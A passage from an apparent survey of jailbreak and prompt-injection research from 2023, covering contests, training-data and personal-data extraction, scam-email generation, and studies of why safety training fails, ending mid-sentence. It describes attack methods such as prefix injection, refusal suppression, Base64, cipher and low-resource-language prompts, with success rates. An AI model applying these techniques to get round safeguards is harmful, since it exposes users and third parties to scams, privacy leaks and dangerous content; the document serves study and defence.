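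In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested how well a developer's instructions could withstand this kind of attack when many people tried it, by running a contest with ten challenges and $37,500 in prizes. Each challenge was a small application, such as a translator or a story writer, whose instructions fixed its task. Entrants supplied the user's input and had to make the model either print a set phrase announcing that it had been hacked or reveal a secret key from the instructions. Both goals were harmless, so the contest measured little besides whether a user could override the developer.

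Entrants could choose among GPT-3, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, and Google's open model FLAN-T5-XXL. Shorter prompts scored higher, and success against GPT-3.5 counted double because it had proved harder to attack in trials. Some challenges blocked certain words or altered the input before it reached the model.

The organisers had followed the best practice of the time and believed their applications were robust. Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days. Nobody ever solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis, and it may have no solution.

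More than 2,800 people took part and wrote over 600,000 prompts. In the practice area, 43,295 of 560,161 prompts succeeded, or 7.7%. Among formally submitted prompts, 34,641 of 41,596 succeeded, or 83.2%. The second rate is higher because people experimented in the practice area and mostly submitted prompts that had worked. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often an attack on a real product would succeed. The nine solved challenges are better evidence of what a persistent attacker could do.

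Several solutions exploited details that the organisers had not considered. One challenge put a backslash before every character, which broke English words into single letters that the model could barely interpret. Contestants wrote in Chinese instead, because a single Chinese character can carry meaning on its own. In other cases, GPT-3.5 often added text after the required phrase, so contestants filled nearly all of the model's limited input and output space with padding, leaving room only for the phrase.

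Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that defences written into the prompt do not work, and that even having another model check the output is not foolproof. They compared the attacks to deceiving a person and suggested the problem might never be fully solved. The contest results support the conclusion about prompts well, at least for these three models. The broader suggestion goes beyond what they tested, since they did not try restricting an application's tools or training a model specifically to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

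### Personal details from ChatGPT and the new Bing

Researchers also tried to extract private data that a model had learned in training or that its search engine could find. In these attacks, a user simply asked for other people's information, without planting any text for the model to read. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns in the spring of 2023, which gave the issue some urgency.

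Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT people's names and asked for their email addresses and phone numbers. Some names came from the energy company Enron's emails, which have long been public and were probably in ChatGPT's training data. Others belonged to university professors who listed their contact details online.

Researchers compared a direct question with two jailbreaks. One used a widely shared prompt that claimed to switch on a developer mode. The other added a forged reply in which ChatGPT accepted that mode, then repeated the question and invited the model to guess if it did not have the answer. The forgery was possible because OpenAI's programming interface let developers supply the earlier turns of a conversation.

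| Email addresses requested | Direct question | Shared jailbreak | Jailbreak with forged reply | Same, most common of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 at Enron's own domain | 0 | 26 | 37 | 52 |
| 100 at other domains in the Enron emails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 professors | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

ChatGPT gave no complete phone number correctly under any of these methods. The Enron result of 52 out of 88 may overstate how much it had memorised, because most of the company's addresses consisted of a first name, a dot and a last name. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has learned this pattern can guess an address it never memorised. ChatGPT's failure on less regular addresses suggests that guessing explains much of its success. But it also reproduced one long Enron email almost word for word, which would be very hard to do by guessing.

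The new Bing required no jailbreak. When asked directly, it gave the correct email address for 47 of the 50 professors and the correct phone number for 24. It could also restore an email address that a professor had disguised to keep automated collectors from harvesting it. Li and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the search engine. The information was already public, but Bing made it much easier to collect personal details for spam or harassment. The researchers report no response from OpenAI or Microsoft.

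### Training data from ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) provided stronger evidence of memorisation in November. The researchers, most at Google DeepMind, studied how much of its training text a model would repeat to someone who did not already have it.

OpenAI kept its training data secret, so the researchers assembled nine terabytes of public web text as a substitute. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in this collection. To check that such matches would not arise by chance, they looked at news articles written after the collection ended. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they set the threshold at twice that length to be safe.

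By this measure, ChatGPT at first seemed to leak very little training data. When the researchers gave it random snippets to continue, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to memorised passages. The figure was 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training.

The researchers then found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word could make it stop behaving like a chatbot. After up to a few hundred repetitions, it began to produce other text, much of it nonsense and some copied from its training data. The attack raised the rate of memorised text about 150-fold. In the strongest configuration, more than 5% of ChatGPT's output was verbatim training text, according to their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*.

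Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 to recover more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included poems, computer code and the contact details of dozens of people. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information. The researchers estimate that an attacker with more money could have extracted about a gigabyte, although they extrapolated this from the behaviour of a much smaller open model.

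The reason repetition has this effect is uncertain. Only words that form a single token worked. Developers train models on documents joined together with a boundary marker between them, and the model learns to disregard any text before the marker. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one token similarly makes the model start a new document. They found some support for this inside an open model, LLaMA 7B.

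The researchers also tested how much memorised text the chat training had concealed. They gave ChatGPT 1,000 of the longest passages they had extracted, each without its last 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, though it had produced all of them before. The related model without chat training completed 75%. A privacy test that used ordinary questions would therefore have missed nearly all of the memorised text.

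The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They thank OpenAI for working with them on a fix. When reporters tried the attack for 404 Media's *Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data*, ChatGPT refused the request. The researchers' blog post distinguishes patching an exploit from patching a vulnerability. Here, refusing to repeat a word blocks one way to extract the memorised text but leaves that text in the model's weights. The memorisation may have been broader, but this exploit worked on no other commercial model the researchers tried.

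### Effects outside the experiments

Few of these attacks had any effect beyond a test. Riedl changed a public service's description of him, and the Stanford student exposed instructions that Microsoft meant to keep private. Nasr and colleagues obtained real people's contact details, but they reported the flaw instead of using the data. Researchers only demonstrated the fraud, the malicious links and the self-forwarding email, and they describe no outside victim who lost money or data.

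This is only weak evidence that nobody was harmed in 2023. A victim of an indirect prompt injection would have seen an ordinary-looking answer and might never have connected a later loss with the chatbot. But the products of the time also limited the damage. In the fraud tests on Bing Chat, the user still had to click a link or type in a password. The self-forwarding email needed an assistant that could read and send messages without asking its owner. This is partly why several observers expected the potential harm to grow as chatbots gained more tools.

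## The forecast of spring 2023

Many of the best-known warnings about jailbreaks appeared between 8 and 14 April 2023. A security company, OpenAI's president, an academic and an independent programmer all expected trouble, though not all of the same kind, and they had different reasons for warning about it.

### Who predicted what

SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started* summarises Matt Burgess's WIRED article of the same title, published on 13 April. Alex Polyakov, the chief executive of Adversa AI, needed only a couple of hours in March to get GPT-4 to write phishing emails and support violence. Security researchers warned that by rushing to deploy generative AI, companies were giving criminals more chances to steal data and cause havoc online. An alarming account could bring readers to Burgess and customers to Polyakov.

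Adversa published its "universal" jailbreak the same day. *Universal LLM Jailbreak* concedes that people can already find instructions for hotwiring a car online. Adversa feared that criminals would use such "toy" jailbreaks once businesses relied on models for important decisions, and that their attacks would be extremely hard to detect or prevent. It reasoned that AI applications have the weaknesses of both software and people, so attackers can use the methods of both hackers and con artists. But Adversa didn't say when these crimes would happen or how many to expect, so almost any later incident could seem to confirm its forecast.

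Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that he expected the stakes to "go up a *lot* over time", Metz reported. In the same post he called "democratized red teaming" one reason OpenAI released its models. That view suited the company because it made early release look like a safety measure. OpenAI took a similar position in its launch announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-4* predicts that safeguards will need "extremely high degrees of reliability" as the risk per token of output rises.

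Mark Riedl, who described a race between patches and new jailbreaks, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, were both academics who were not selling a chatbot. Osborne told Tech Monitor that nobody knew how to stop jailbreaking and that he saw no plausible solution. He had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and he cited jailbreaks as a reason for the pause. Leyla Hujer, co-founder of the AI safety firm Preamble, thought jailbreaks would be hard to eliminate because human language is so complex. Her firm worked with OpenAI and was using one language model to attack another to find jailbreaks faster.

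Willison made the most specific forecast in his 14 April essay *Prompt injection: What's the worst that can happen?* He argued that tricking an application does little harm if only the person who tricked it sees the result, but becomes dangerous when the model can run searches, send messages or execute code. He had written a plugin that let ChatGPT query a user's database, and he imagined someone installing it alongside an email plugin. An attacker could then send an email instructing ChatGPT to look up customer records and put them in a link, which would send the records to the attacker when the user clicked it. Willison demonstrated the database part of this attack on his plugin. He worried most about the growing number of possible plugin combinations.

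He also cited a second experiment by Riedl. This time the hidden note addressed Bing directly and asked it to mention that Riedl was an expert in time travel, and Bing did.

Willison doubted that filters would solve the problem. He wrote that many of them worked 95% of the time, but that attackers would look for the other 5% and probably share what they found on Reddit. He recommended that assistants show users an email before sending it, but admitted that an attacker could still trick someone into clicking a link. His warning went against his interests as a developer, because he wanted to build such applications himself and complained that the more ambitious ones lost their appeal if he couldn't protect them.

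### Three claims and how to test them

These forecasts contain three claims. The first is that people will keep finding new jailbreaks however many the companies patch, as Riedl, Osborne and Hujer expected. The second is that more capable models will offer more openings and also be better at carrying out attacks. The third, which Adversa, Brockman and Willison all made in some form, is that each successful attack will do more harm once models have tools and real tasks. Any of these could be true without the others, so jailbreaks could stay common but mostly harmless, or become rare but occasionally disastrous.

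| Claim | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Outsiders jailbreak each new generation of chatbots, including those whose makers trained them against all earlier attacks | Skilled people search for months, with good rewards on offer, and find nothing that works |
| Capability | With similar safety training, stronger models give in more often, or fall to attacks that weaker models cannot follow; stronger models also write better attacks | With similar safety training, stronger models resist better, and they add little to what human attackers can do |
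| Damage | Documented losses per successful attack grow as companies give models more access | Companies connect models widely and losses stay small, or attackers could have done the same harm without the attack |

The effort each jailbreak takes is a more useful measure than whether jailbreaks persist, because a single new one each year would make the persistence claim literally true. That effort was low in early 2023, when Polyakov needed a couple of hours to jailbreak GPT-4 and Alex Albert needed about a day. If a later system took a team of specialists weeks to jailbreak, the claim would still hold, but far fewer people could do it.

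OpenAI's conduct that April fits the persistence claim. On 11 April, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. It offered up to $20,000 but excluded jailbreak prompts, as Daily Maverick (2023) noted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) quotes the company's explanation that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program". The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* quotes OpenAI as saying that fixing them often took "substantial research and a broader approach". In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate public bounty for safety and abuse risks.

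The capability claim is harder to test because companies usually change a model's abilities and its safety training together. Vaibhav Kumar, the student who had helped Albert with his GPT-4 jailbreak, told Tech Monitor that his technique still worked on GPT-4 at its release, though the output was less toxic than before. But he expected models that could interpret pictures to give attackers a new way in. GPT-4 followed system prompts more closely than its predecessor, which developers wanted, but OpenAI acknowledged that these prompts were also the easiest way to jailbreak it. Wei and colleagues argued that summer that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem.

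A count of incidents isn't enough to test the damage claim. Total losses could rise because more people use chatbots, even if the typical attack did no more harm than before. Jailbreaks and prompt injections also need separate counts, because Adversa's forecast covered both while Willison's examples were all injections. Large losses from malicious emails would support him without showing that jailbreaks had become more dangerous.

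Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Tech Monitor that a failing AI system in critical infrastructure, with possible mass casualties, is a very different problem from a chatbot that says offensive things. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks, gives a milder example. An outside tester connected an early version of GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and checking suppliers, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI warned that someone could do the same with a dangerous compound. The test needed no jailbreak, but it showed how tools could let a model help with a purchase rather than only answer questions.

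### The price of a scam email

The capability claim had some experimental support by February 2023. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* that the better a model follows instructions, the more it behaves like a computer program, so attackers can adapt old methods of hiding malicious code. The researchers split a forbidden request into harmless parts for the model to reassemble, misspelled sensitive words, or placed the request in a story. Only a fairly capable model can reassemble the parts and act on the result.

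The researchers tried these methods on OpenAI's models in 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product endorsements. Without an attack, OpenAI's safeguards stopped all ten requests for hate speech and conspiracy theories, but let through all ten for scams and endorsements and three of the five for phishing. Misspelling and storytelling got all 25 requests through, and splitting got 24 through. The researchers wrote every prompt in nine attempts or fewer.

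Kang and colleagues then had five models write scam emails and asked people to rate how convincing the emails were from 1 to 5. The original GPT-3, a large model without instruction training, averaged 1.7 for its opening emails. A small model with instruction training averaged 2.3. ChatGPT and a related OpenAI model, both large and instruction-trained, averaged 4.4 and 4.3. This is good evidence that the training that made models useful also made them better at writing scams, although the ratings don't measure how many recipients would send money.

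The researchers estimated that a model could write such an email for $0.0064 to $0.016, compared with about $0.10 for a person. They based the human figure on the lowest call-centre wage they could find, $1.24 an hour in 2007, or roughly $1.80 after inflation. They assumed that writing a personalised scam takes as long as a typical call, 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A second estimate for a person, based on the cost of paying people to write summaries, was $0.15 to $0.45.

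The two figures for the model are inconsistent. The lower one uses OpenAI's price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens for the related model, which implies an email of about 320 tokens. The higher one uses a public estimate that ChatGPT cost $0.0003 per token to run. At that rate, a 320-token email would cost nearly $0.10, about as much as one from the human writer. The conclusion probably still holds, because when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, it charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output, or about two cents for the same email, plus a little for the prompt.

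A more serious limitation is that Kang and colleagues counted only the cost of writing the text once an attack worked. A fraudster also has to find victims, keep accounts open, answer suspicious replies and collect the money. If those tasks make up most of the cost, making the writing six or fifteen times cheaper reduces the total cost by a much smaller factor.

Kang and colleagues worked at universities and had some funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for research on AI risks. They reported their attacks to OpenAI on 3 January. The company's updates blocked many of the exact prompts, but modified versions still worked, which fits the persistence claim.

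### Reasons to expect less trouble

OpenAI's main evidence of progress was that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 in the company's internal tests. Those tests used prompts meant to draw out forbidden or sensitive answers. The reduction is relative, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 20 of every 100 such requests, GPT-4 would have answered three or four.

There is little reason to doubt that GPT-4 refused more often, even though OpenAI chose the test and was selling the model. But the test used a fixed set of prompts, while a person writing a jailbreak can change the prompt after a refusal. In tests by Liu and colleagues, jailbreaks got GPT-4 to answer most questions on subjects it normally refused. OpenAI wrote that training GPT-4 on attempts to get around its refusals had made it more robust, but that this "does not fully solve" the problem of jailbreaks.

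The choice of prompts greatly affects how often a model gives unsafe answers, even without an attacker who adapts. In February 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported that a later model avoided unsafe answers on 99% of a standard set of requests and 85% of a harder set, so unsafe answers were 15 times as common on the harder set.

People who doubted the forecast could also point out that most jailbreak prompts didn't last, as Albert had found when GPT-4 came out. When a prompt soon stops working, fewer people can copy it in time, and it is harder to build a criminal business on it. But this is weak evidence about how quickly someone will write a replacement.

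Much of what people extracted with the prompts was also available elsewhere, as Adversa admitted about hotwiring, so anyone who could find it with a search engine gained mostly convenience. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that much of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior", though she thought people could put it to less playful uses.

Some criminals were certainly interested. In Communications of the ACM, Nicole Sette of the investigations firm Kroll says her company saw users of hacking forums discussing ways around ChatGPT's restrictions in March 2023. But she adds that most researchers still considered chatbots poor at creating new code. That judgement depended on the limits of the models of the time, as did the argument that the information was already freely available. Both become weaker if a model can do something that neither a search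 engine nor an ordinary criminal can.

Somewhat later, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argued more broadly in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that safety training had solved a different problem. Earlier models could produce bigoted text in reply to an innocent prompt, which made them unfit for a mass-market product. ChatGPT rarely did this unless a user tried to make it.

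Narayanan and colleagues argued that safety training would never be enough to stop a determined attacker. A government could train its own model. A scammer with a small budget could pay someone to remove the safety training from an open-weight model, and people had already released models altered in this way. Neither would need to jailbreak ChatGPT. They concluded that society should protect the likely targets, such as social media and vulnerable software.

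That left casual users, such as a teenager who wants to harass a classmate and won't install an open model. The company can also defend against these users by searching its logs for known attacks and blocking accounts. Narayanan and colleagues compared this to content moderation on social media, where any single failure usually does little harm. They were academics with no chatbot to defend, but they too were taking a side on policy, because they were answering people who cited jailbreaks as grounds for a pause.

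Their argument depends on attackers having a good enough substitute for commercial models. Open models were probably sufficient for spam and disinformation, as they said. But if the best commercial models could help with a dangerous task that no open model could, a jailbreak would greatly help a group too small to train its own model. A related essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, also makes an exception for material that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

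Narayanan and colleagues largely agreed with Willison about prompt injection. They wrote that the right comparison for applications with access to personal data, such as Bard once Google had connected it to Gmail and Google Docs, was software security, where one failure can be catastrophic. They added that the comparison with content moderation might also stop fitting other AI systems as companies gave them more autonomy.

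## Why safety training could be bypassed

People who wrote jailbreaks in early 2023 expected to find more mainly because they always had. Their success could equally have come from ordinary bugs in a new product or from a training method that leaves gaps however carefully a company applies it. In July 2023, Wei and colleagues argued for the second explanation. They traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots, used those weaknesses to design new attacks, and tested the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

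### Competing objectives

Chatbots are trained to produce plausible text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third, either by making a refusal an implausible continuation of the text or by including a harmless-looking instruction that a refusal would break. Wei and colleagues call this weakness "competing objectives".

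Their simplest example is prefix injection, in which the user tells the chatbot to begin its answer with a phrase that sounds like the start of a willing reply. The model tends to comply because the instruction is harmless and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. The model then has to continue from that phrase. Refusals rarely follow cheerful agreement in its pretraining text, so it is now more likely to answer than to refuse.

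Refusal suppression uses a prompt that sets style rules excluding the usual wording of a refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers. A model that follows these rules is less likely to generate the tokens that normally begin a refusal. Once it has started an answer, it will probably finish it, because text seldom reverses course halfway. A related method bans long words, which makes the formal prose of a typical refusal hard to produce.

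Hobbyists had been exploiting the same weakness, competing objectives, without a name for it. DAN combines dense instructions for playing a character with a fixed opening for every answer. Competing objectives may also explain why Yu and colleagues cut one prompt's success by almost half by deleting the instruction that the character never refuse.

### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model picks up abilities that its developer never paired with examples of refusal. If a user makes a forbidden request in a form that safety training didn't cover, the model may understand it well enough to answer but fail to refuse as it would in plain English. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation, because the model's ability to follow instructions extends to kinds of text where its safety training doesn't carry over.

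Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which a computer can decode instantly. Pretraining data apparently contained enough Base64 for large models to learn to read it and follow instructions written in it, but the people who prepared the safety training probably had little reason to include harmful requests in that form. Wei and colleagues had to infer this because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their training data secret.

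Other disguises include simple ciphers, Pig Latin, synonyms for sensitive words, and splitting words into pieces, which Kang and colleagues had tried in February. Some attacks of this kind don't disguise the request. One puts the forbidden request in the middle of several unrelated ones, and another asks for an article in the style of a website that the model knows from pretraining but that safety training probably never covered.

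### The test on GPT-4 and Claude

Wei and colleagues compared 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged. Four were popular role-play prompts from Jailbreak Chat. Most of the others exploited one or both of the two weaknesses.

The researchers started with 32 harmful requests that the companies already knew about. They took all 16 examples from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and another 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data. For a second set, they had GPT-4 write 500 requests, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. They did not look at this set until they had collected the data, so they could not fit the attacks to it. They ran the tests in late April and early May 2023 at a temperature of zero, and labelled about 5,500 answers by hand.

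The strongest method combined prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64 and several restrictions on style and format. It succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. Its success rates on the 317 held-out requests were similar, at 93% and 87%, so the first result did not come from tuning the attack to a few examples.

Claude v1.3 resisted role play much better than GPT-4 did. The role-play prompt AIM, one of the most popular on Jailbreak Chat at the time, succeeded on 75% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. (*Jailbroken* reports a success rate of zero for all role play on Claude, but its results table shows one role-play prompt succeeding on 9% of requests, or three.) Claude also refused a harmless question about a mythical creature when the researchers put it inside role-play prompts. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to react to the role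 play, much as GPT-3.5 reacted to familiar jailbreaks after OpenAI's November patch.

That training did not protect Claude from the other methods. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks got an answer from Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4. This 100% success rate counts a request as answered if any of the 28 attacks worked, so it can't be compared with the rates for single methods. On the larger set of requests, the researchers ran only the three strongest methods, and at least one of them worked on 96% of the requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

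Wei and colleagues checked whether the attacks worked for the proposed reasons by repeating some of them with one part changed, a test called an ablation.

| Method, on the 32 requests | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Same, with a neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Same, with the rules reversed to encourage refusal | 0% | 0% |
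| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 for the answer only | 6% | 3% |

With 32 requests, each success changes the success rate by about three percentage points. On GPT-4, one kind of prefix succeeded seven times and the other twice, a difference that could partly be luck. Neither worked on Claude, so the comparison there is uninformative. The result for refusal suppression is firmer. Reversing the rules reduced successes from eight to none on GPT-4 and from five to none on Claude, though the reversed rules could also have made refusals more likely than with no rules at all.

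In the Base64 tests, encoding both the request and the answer worked far better than encoding only one. Wei and colleagues infer that a model's partly written answer affects whether it then refuses, and that an encoded answer gives it less of a cue to refuse. They also conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but their table offers little support for this. Encoding only the request succeeded three times on GPT-4 and never on Claude, while encoding only the answer succeeded twice on GPT-4 and once on Claude.

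### What changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The researchers ran the same 32 requests on GPT-3.5, the smaller and less capable of the two OpenAI models.

| Method | GPT-3.5: answered | GPT-3.5: unclear | GPT-4: answered | GPT-4: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (role play) | 97% | 0% | 75% | 6% |
| Developer-mode role play with a rant | 97% | 0% | 50% | 3% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 3% | 91% | 34% | 0% |
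| At least one method | 100% | not applicable | 100% | not applicable |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, AIM's successes fell from 31 of 32 requests to 24, while Base64's rose from one to 11. Base64 succeeded more often on GPT-4 because GPT-4 could read the requests, of which it answered 11 and refused 21. GPT-3.5 answered one, refused two, and gave replies to the other 29 that neither refused nor answered the question, typically because it could not read the input. It also failed on the harmless control question in Base64, so it was not being cautious. GPT-3.5 answered one of the three requests it apparently understood, which is about GPT-4's rate, but three requests are too few to compare.

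Base64 attacks failed on GPT-3.5 because it could not decode the prompts. Attacks that combined several techniques also failed on GPT-3.5, which could not follow such complicated prompts, but one of them was the most effective attack on GPT-4.

These figures were the most direct evidence for the capability claim in 2023, and they support only part of it. GPT-4 was vulnerable to attacks whose instructions its predecessor could not follow, but it was harder to jailbreak with the prompts that ordinary users were copying from websites. As in the other comparisons of the two models, more safety training may account for some of that improvement.

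### The case that scale would not be enough

Wei and colleagues went on to argue that larger models and more data would not by themselves remove either weakness.

Their argument about competing objectives starts from what the developer optimises. They believe that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with a method like that of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. In simplified form, the developer adjusts the weights to maximise

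*R* − *aD* + *bL*

where *R* is a reward for answers that human raters would prefer, *D* measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from what they were before this stage, *L* measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and *a* and *b* set the importance of each term. The last two terms keep the model fluent and useful. They also mean that the developer gives up some safety whenever more of it would cost too much in plausible text. A larger model trained on the same formula makes the same trade. As evidence, the researchers point out that the principles behind attacks on GPT-3 also worked on GPT-4, even if individual prompts needed changes. They suggest that developers may have to bring human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards.

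The formula shows that a trade-off exists but not how large it is. A developer might make the trade-off small enough that few attackers could use it.

The argument about mismatched generalisation is stronger, because the Base64 result illustrates it. Each new ability is another form in which a user can make a forbidden request, and abilities can be combined, so the number of forms to cover may grow much faster than the number of abilities. Wei and colleagues made a guess about one of them. ROT13 is a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. GPT-4 could not read it reliably. It gave unclear answers to 62% of requests in ROT13 and answered 16%. A successor such as GPT-5, they wrote, might be able to follow such instructions, and its developer would then have one more form to protect. (Whether later models became easier to jailbreak in this way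 is a matter for the tests of 2024 to 2026.)

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* concluded that chatbots need "safety-capability parity", or safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. An external filter that can't decode Base64 will let through both an encoded request and an encoded answer. Human reviewers have the same difficulty, and it would get worse if models learned to hide messages inside innocent-looking text.

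Models could also help with the attacks. In one method, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive phrases in a request so that the researchers could split them up. This succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 itself and 59% with Claude. In another, the researchers asked each model to devise its own way of disguising a request. GPT-4 chose Spanish with some letters replaced by digits and symbols, and Claude chose Base64. This method succeeded on 22% of requests with GPT-4 and 12% with Claude.

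The argument concerns only scale, so it does not imply that companies cannot keep up. A developer who extended safety training to every form of input the model can read would meet the demand for parity. Developers may not know all of these forms, however, because they often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

### Languages with little training data

If mismatched generalisation is a real cause, safety training should also fail in human languages that it barely covered. Yong, Menghini and Bach tested this in autumn 2023 in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection, into 12 languages. They sent these to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, without role play or any other trick, and translated the answers back into English. They classified the answers by hand under the three headings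 that Wei and colleagues had used.

| Amount of text available for training | Languages | Success rate in each language | Success in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani | 16% to 53% | 79% |
| Moderate | Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew | 2% to 13% | 22% |
| Plentiful | Mandarin, Arabic, Italian, Hindi | 1% to 7% | 11% |

GPT-4 answered just under 1% of the instructions in English. Comparing that with the 79% for the rarer languages exaggerates the effect of language, because the attacker had one try in English and four in the rarer languages. The three groups in the table can be compared fairly because each had four tries, and the gap between them is still large. A single try in Zulu succeeded for 53% of the instructions.

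The pattern fits the explanation well. GPT-4 could process Zulu well enough to answer, and its safety training had probably included little or no Zulu. Attacks in Hmong and Guarani succeeded less often because GPT-4 often misinterpreted the requests. About two thirds of its answers in those languages were unclear. Sometimes it only named the language or translated the request, and in one case it treated a request for a computer script as one about a play. Such an attack works best in a language that the model can process well enough to answer but that its safety training barely covered.

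The translation cost two cents per 1,000 characters and required no skill. Yong and colleagues add that the same gap leaves people who aren't attempting an attack with weaker protection from harmful answers when they use a chatbot in one of these languages. By their count, about 1.2 billion people speak such languages.

Yong and colleagues also ran some of the earlier attacks on the same 520 instructions. AIM still succeeded on 56%. Base64 worked on only one (0.19%), compared with 34% in the tests by Wei and colleagues that spring. The two studies used different requests, but that can hardly explain such a large drop, and Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protection against the Base64 attack. If so, a company could fix this kind of weakness within months of researchers pointing it out.

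### Ciphers

Fixing one weakness did not fix similar ones. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested other encodings on the June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompt told the model it was an expert in a cipher, explained how the cipher worked, and gave three sample exchanges, written in the cipher, in which the assistant answered harmful questions. The researchers then sent an encoded request and decoded the reply with a program. They used 199 requests on each of 11 subjects, in English and Chinese, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were unsafe.

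The most effective encoding in English was ASCII, which represents each letter as a number. With it, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers 23.7% of the time and GPT-4 72.1% of the time, averaged across topics. The researchers concluded that more powerful models respond less safely in cipher.

The researchers' own check of 50 answers per cipher suggests that GPT-4 understood the questions more often than GPT-3.5 and was probably no more willing to help. On requests about crime, only 48% of GPT-3.5's replies in ASCII made sense and fitted the question, while all of GPT-4's did. The rates of unsafe answers on that subject were 37.2% for GPT-3.5 and 68.3% for GPT-4. If the unsafe answers were all among those that made sense, about 78% of GPT-3.5's sensible answers were unsafe, compared with 68% of GPT-4's.

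Much of the attack's success also came from the sample exchanges. The success rate of ASCII on GPT-4 fell from 68.3% to 6.5% when Yuan and colleagues removed them, and to 2.0% when they used harmless examples instead. The harmful examples had little effect without a cipher, succeeding only 1.0% of the time in plain English. Other ciphers depended less on the harmful examples. Morse code still succeeded 39.7% of the time with harmless ones, down from 55.3%.

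One result is hard to explain as mismatched generalisation. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-4 that the conversation was in cipher but wrote everything, including the request, in plain English. This succeeded on 70.9% of the requests about crime, but on only 1.0% when they replaced the mention of a cipher with the word "English". They suggest that the model has a secret cipher of its own. A simpler possibility is that the prompt worked as role play, with the model treating the harmful examples as a script to continue, which would make it a case of competing objectives. An attack can exploit both weaknesses, and its success rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

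Yuan and colleagues also made up a cipher with a random alphabet, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The cipher failed as an attack even with more than ten examples. This fits the view that such attacks depend on something the model has already learned.

The best evidence against the claim in the title "GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe" comes from a smaller test on other models. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave sensible replies to 96% of a set of requests encoded in ASCII, and none of its replies were unsafe. It could evidently read the encoding and use it to refuse. The test used only about 50 requests, and Anthropic's training may have included something similar. Even so, the result shows that a capable model need not be unsafe in every form of input it can read.

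### A theorem about behaviour that training suppresses

In April 2023, before any of these experiments appeared, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues tried to prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that jailbreaks must exist. Their theorem applies to any behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated.

"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad source has weight α, which may be tiny, and the good source has weight 1 − α. Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The bad source has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever prompt comes before it. The quantity β is a minimum for how strongly, on average, each new sentence from the bad source indicates that the text came from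 that source rather than the good one.

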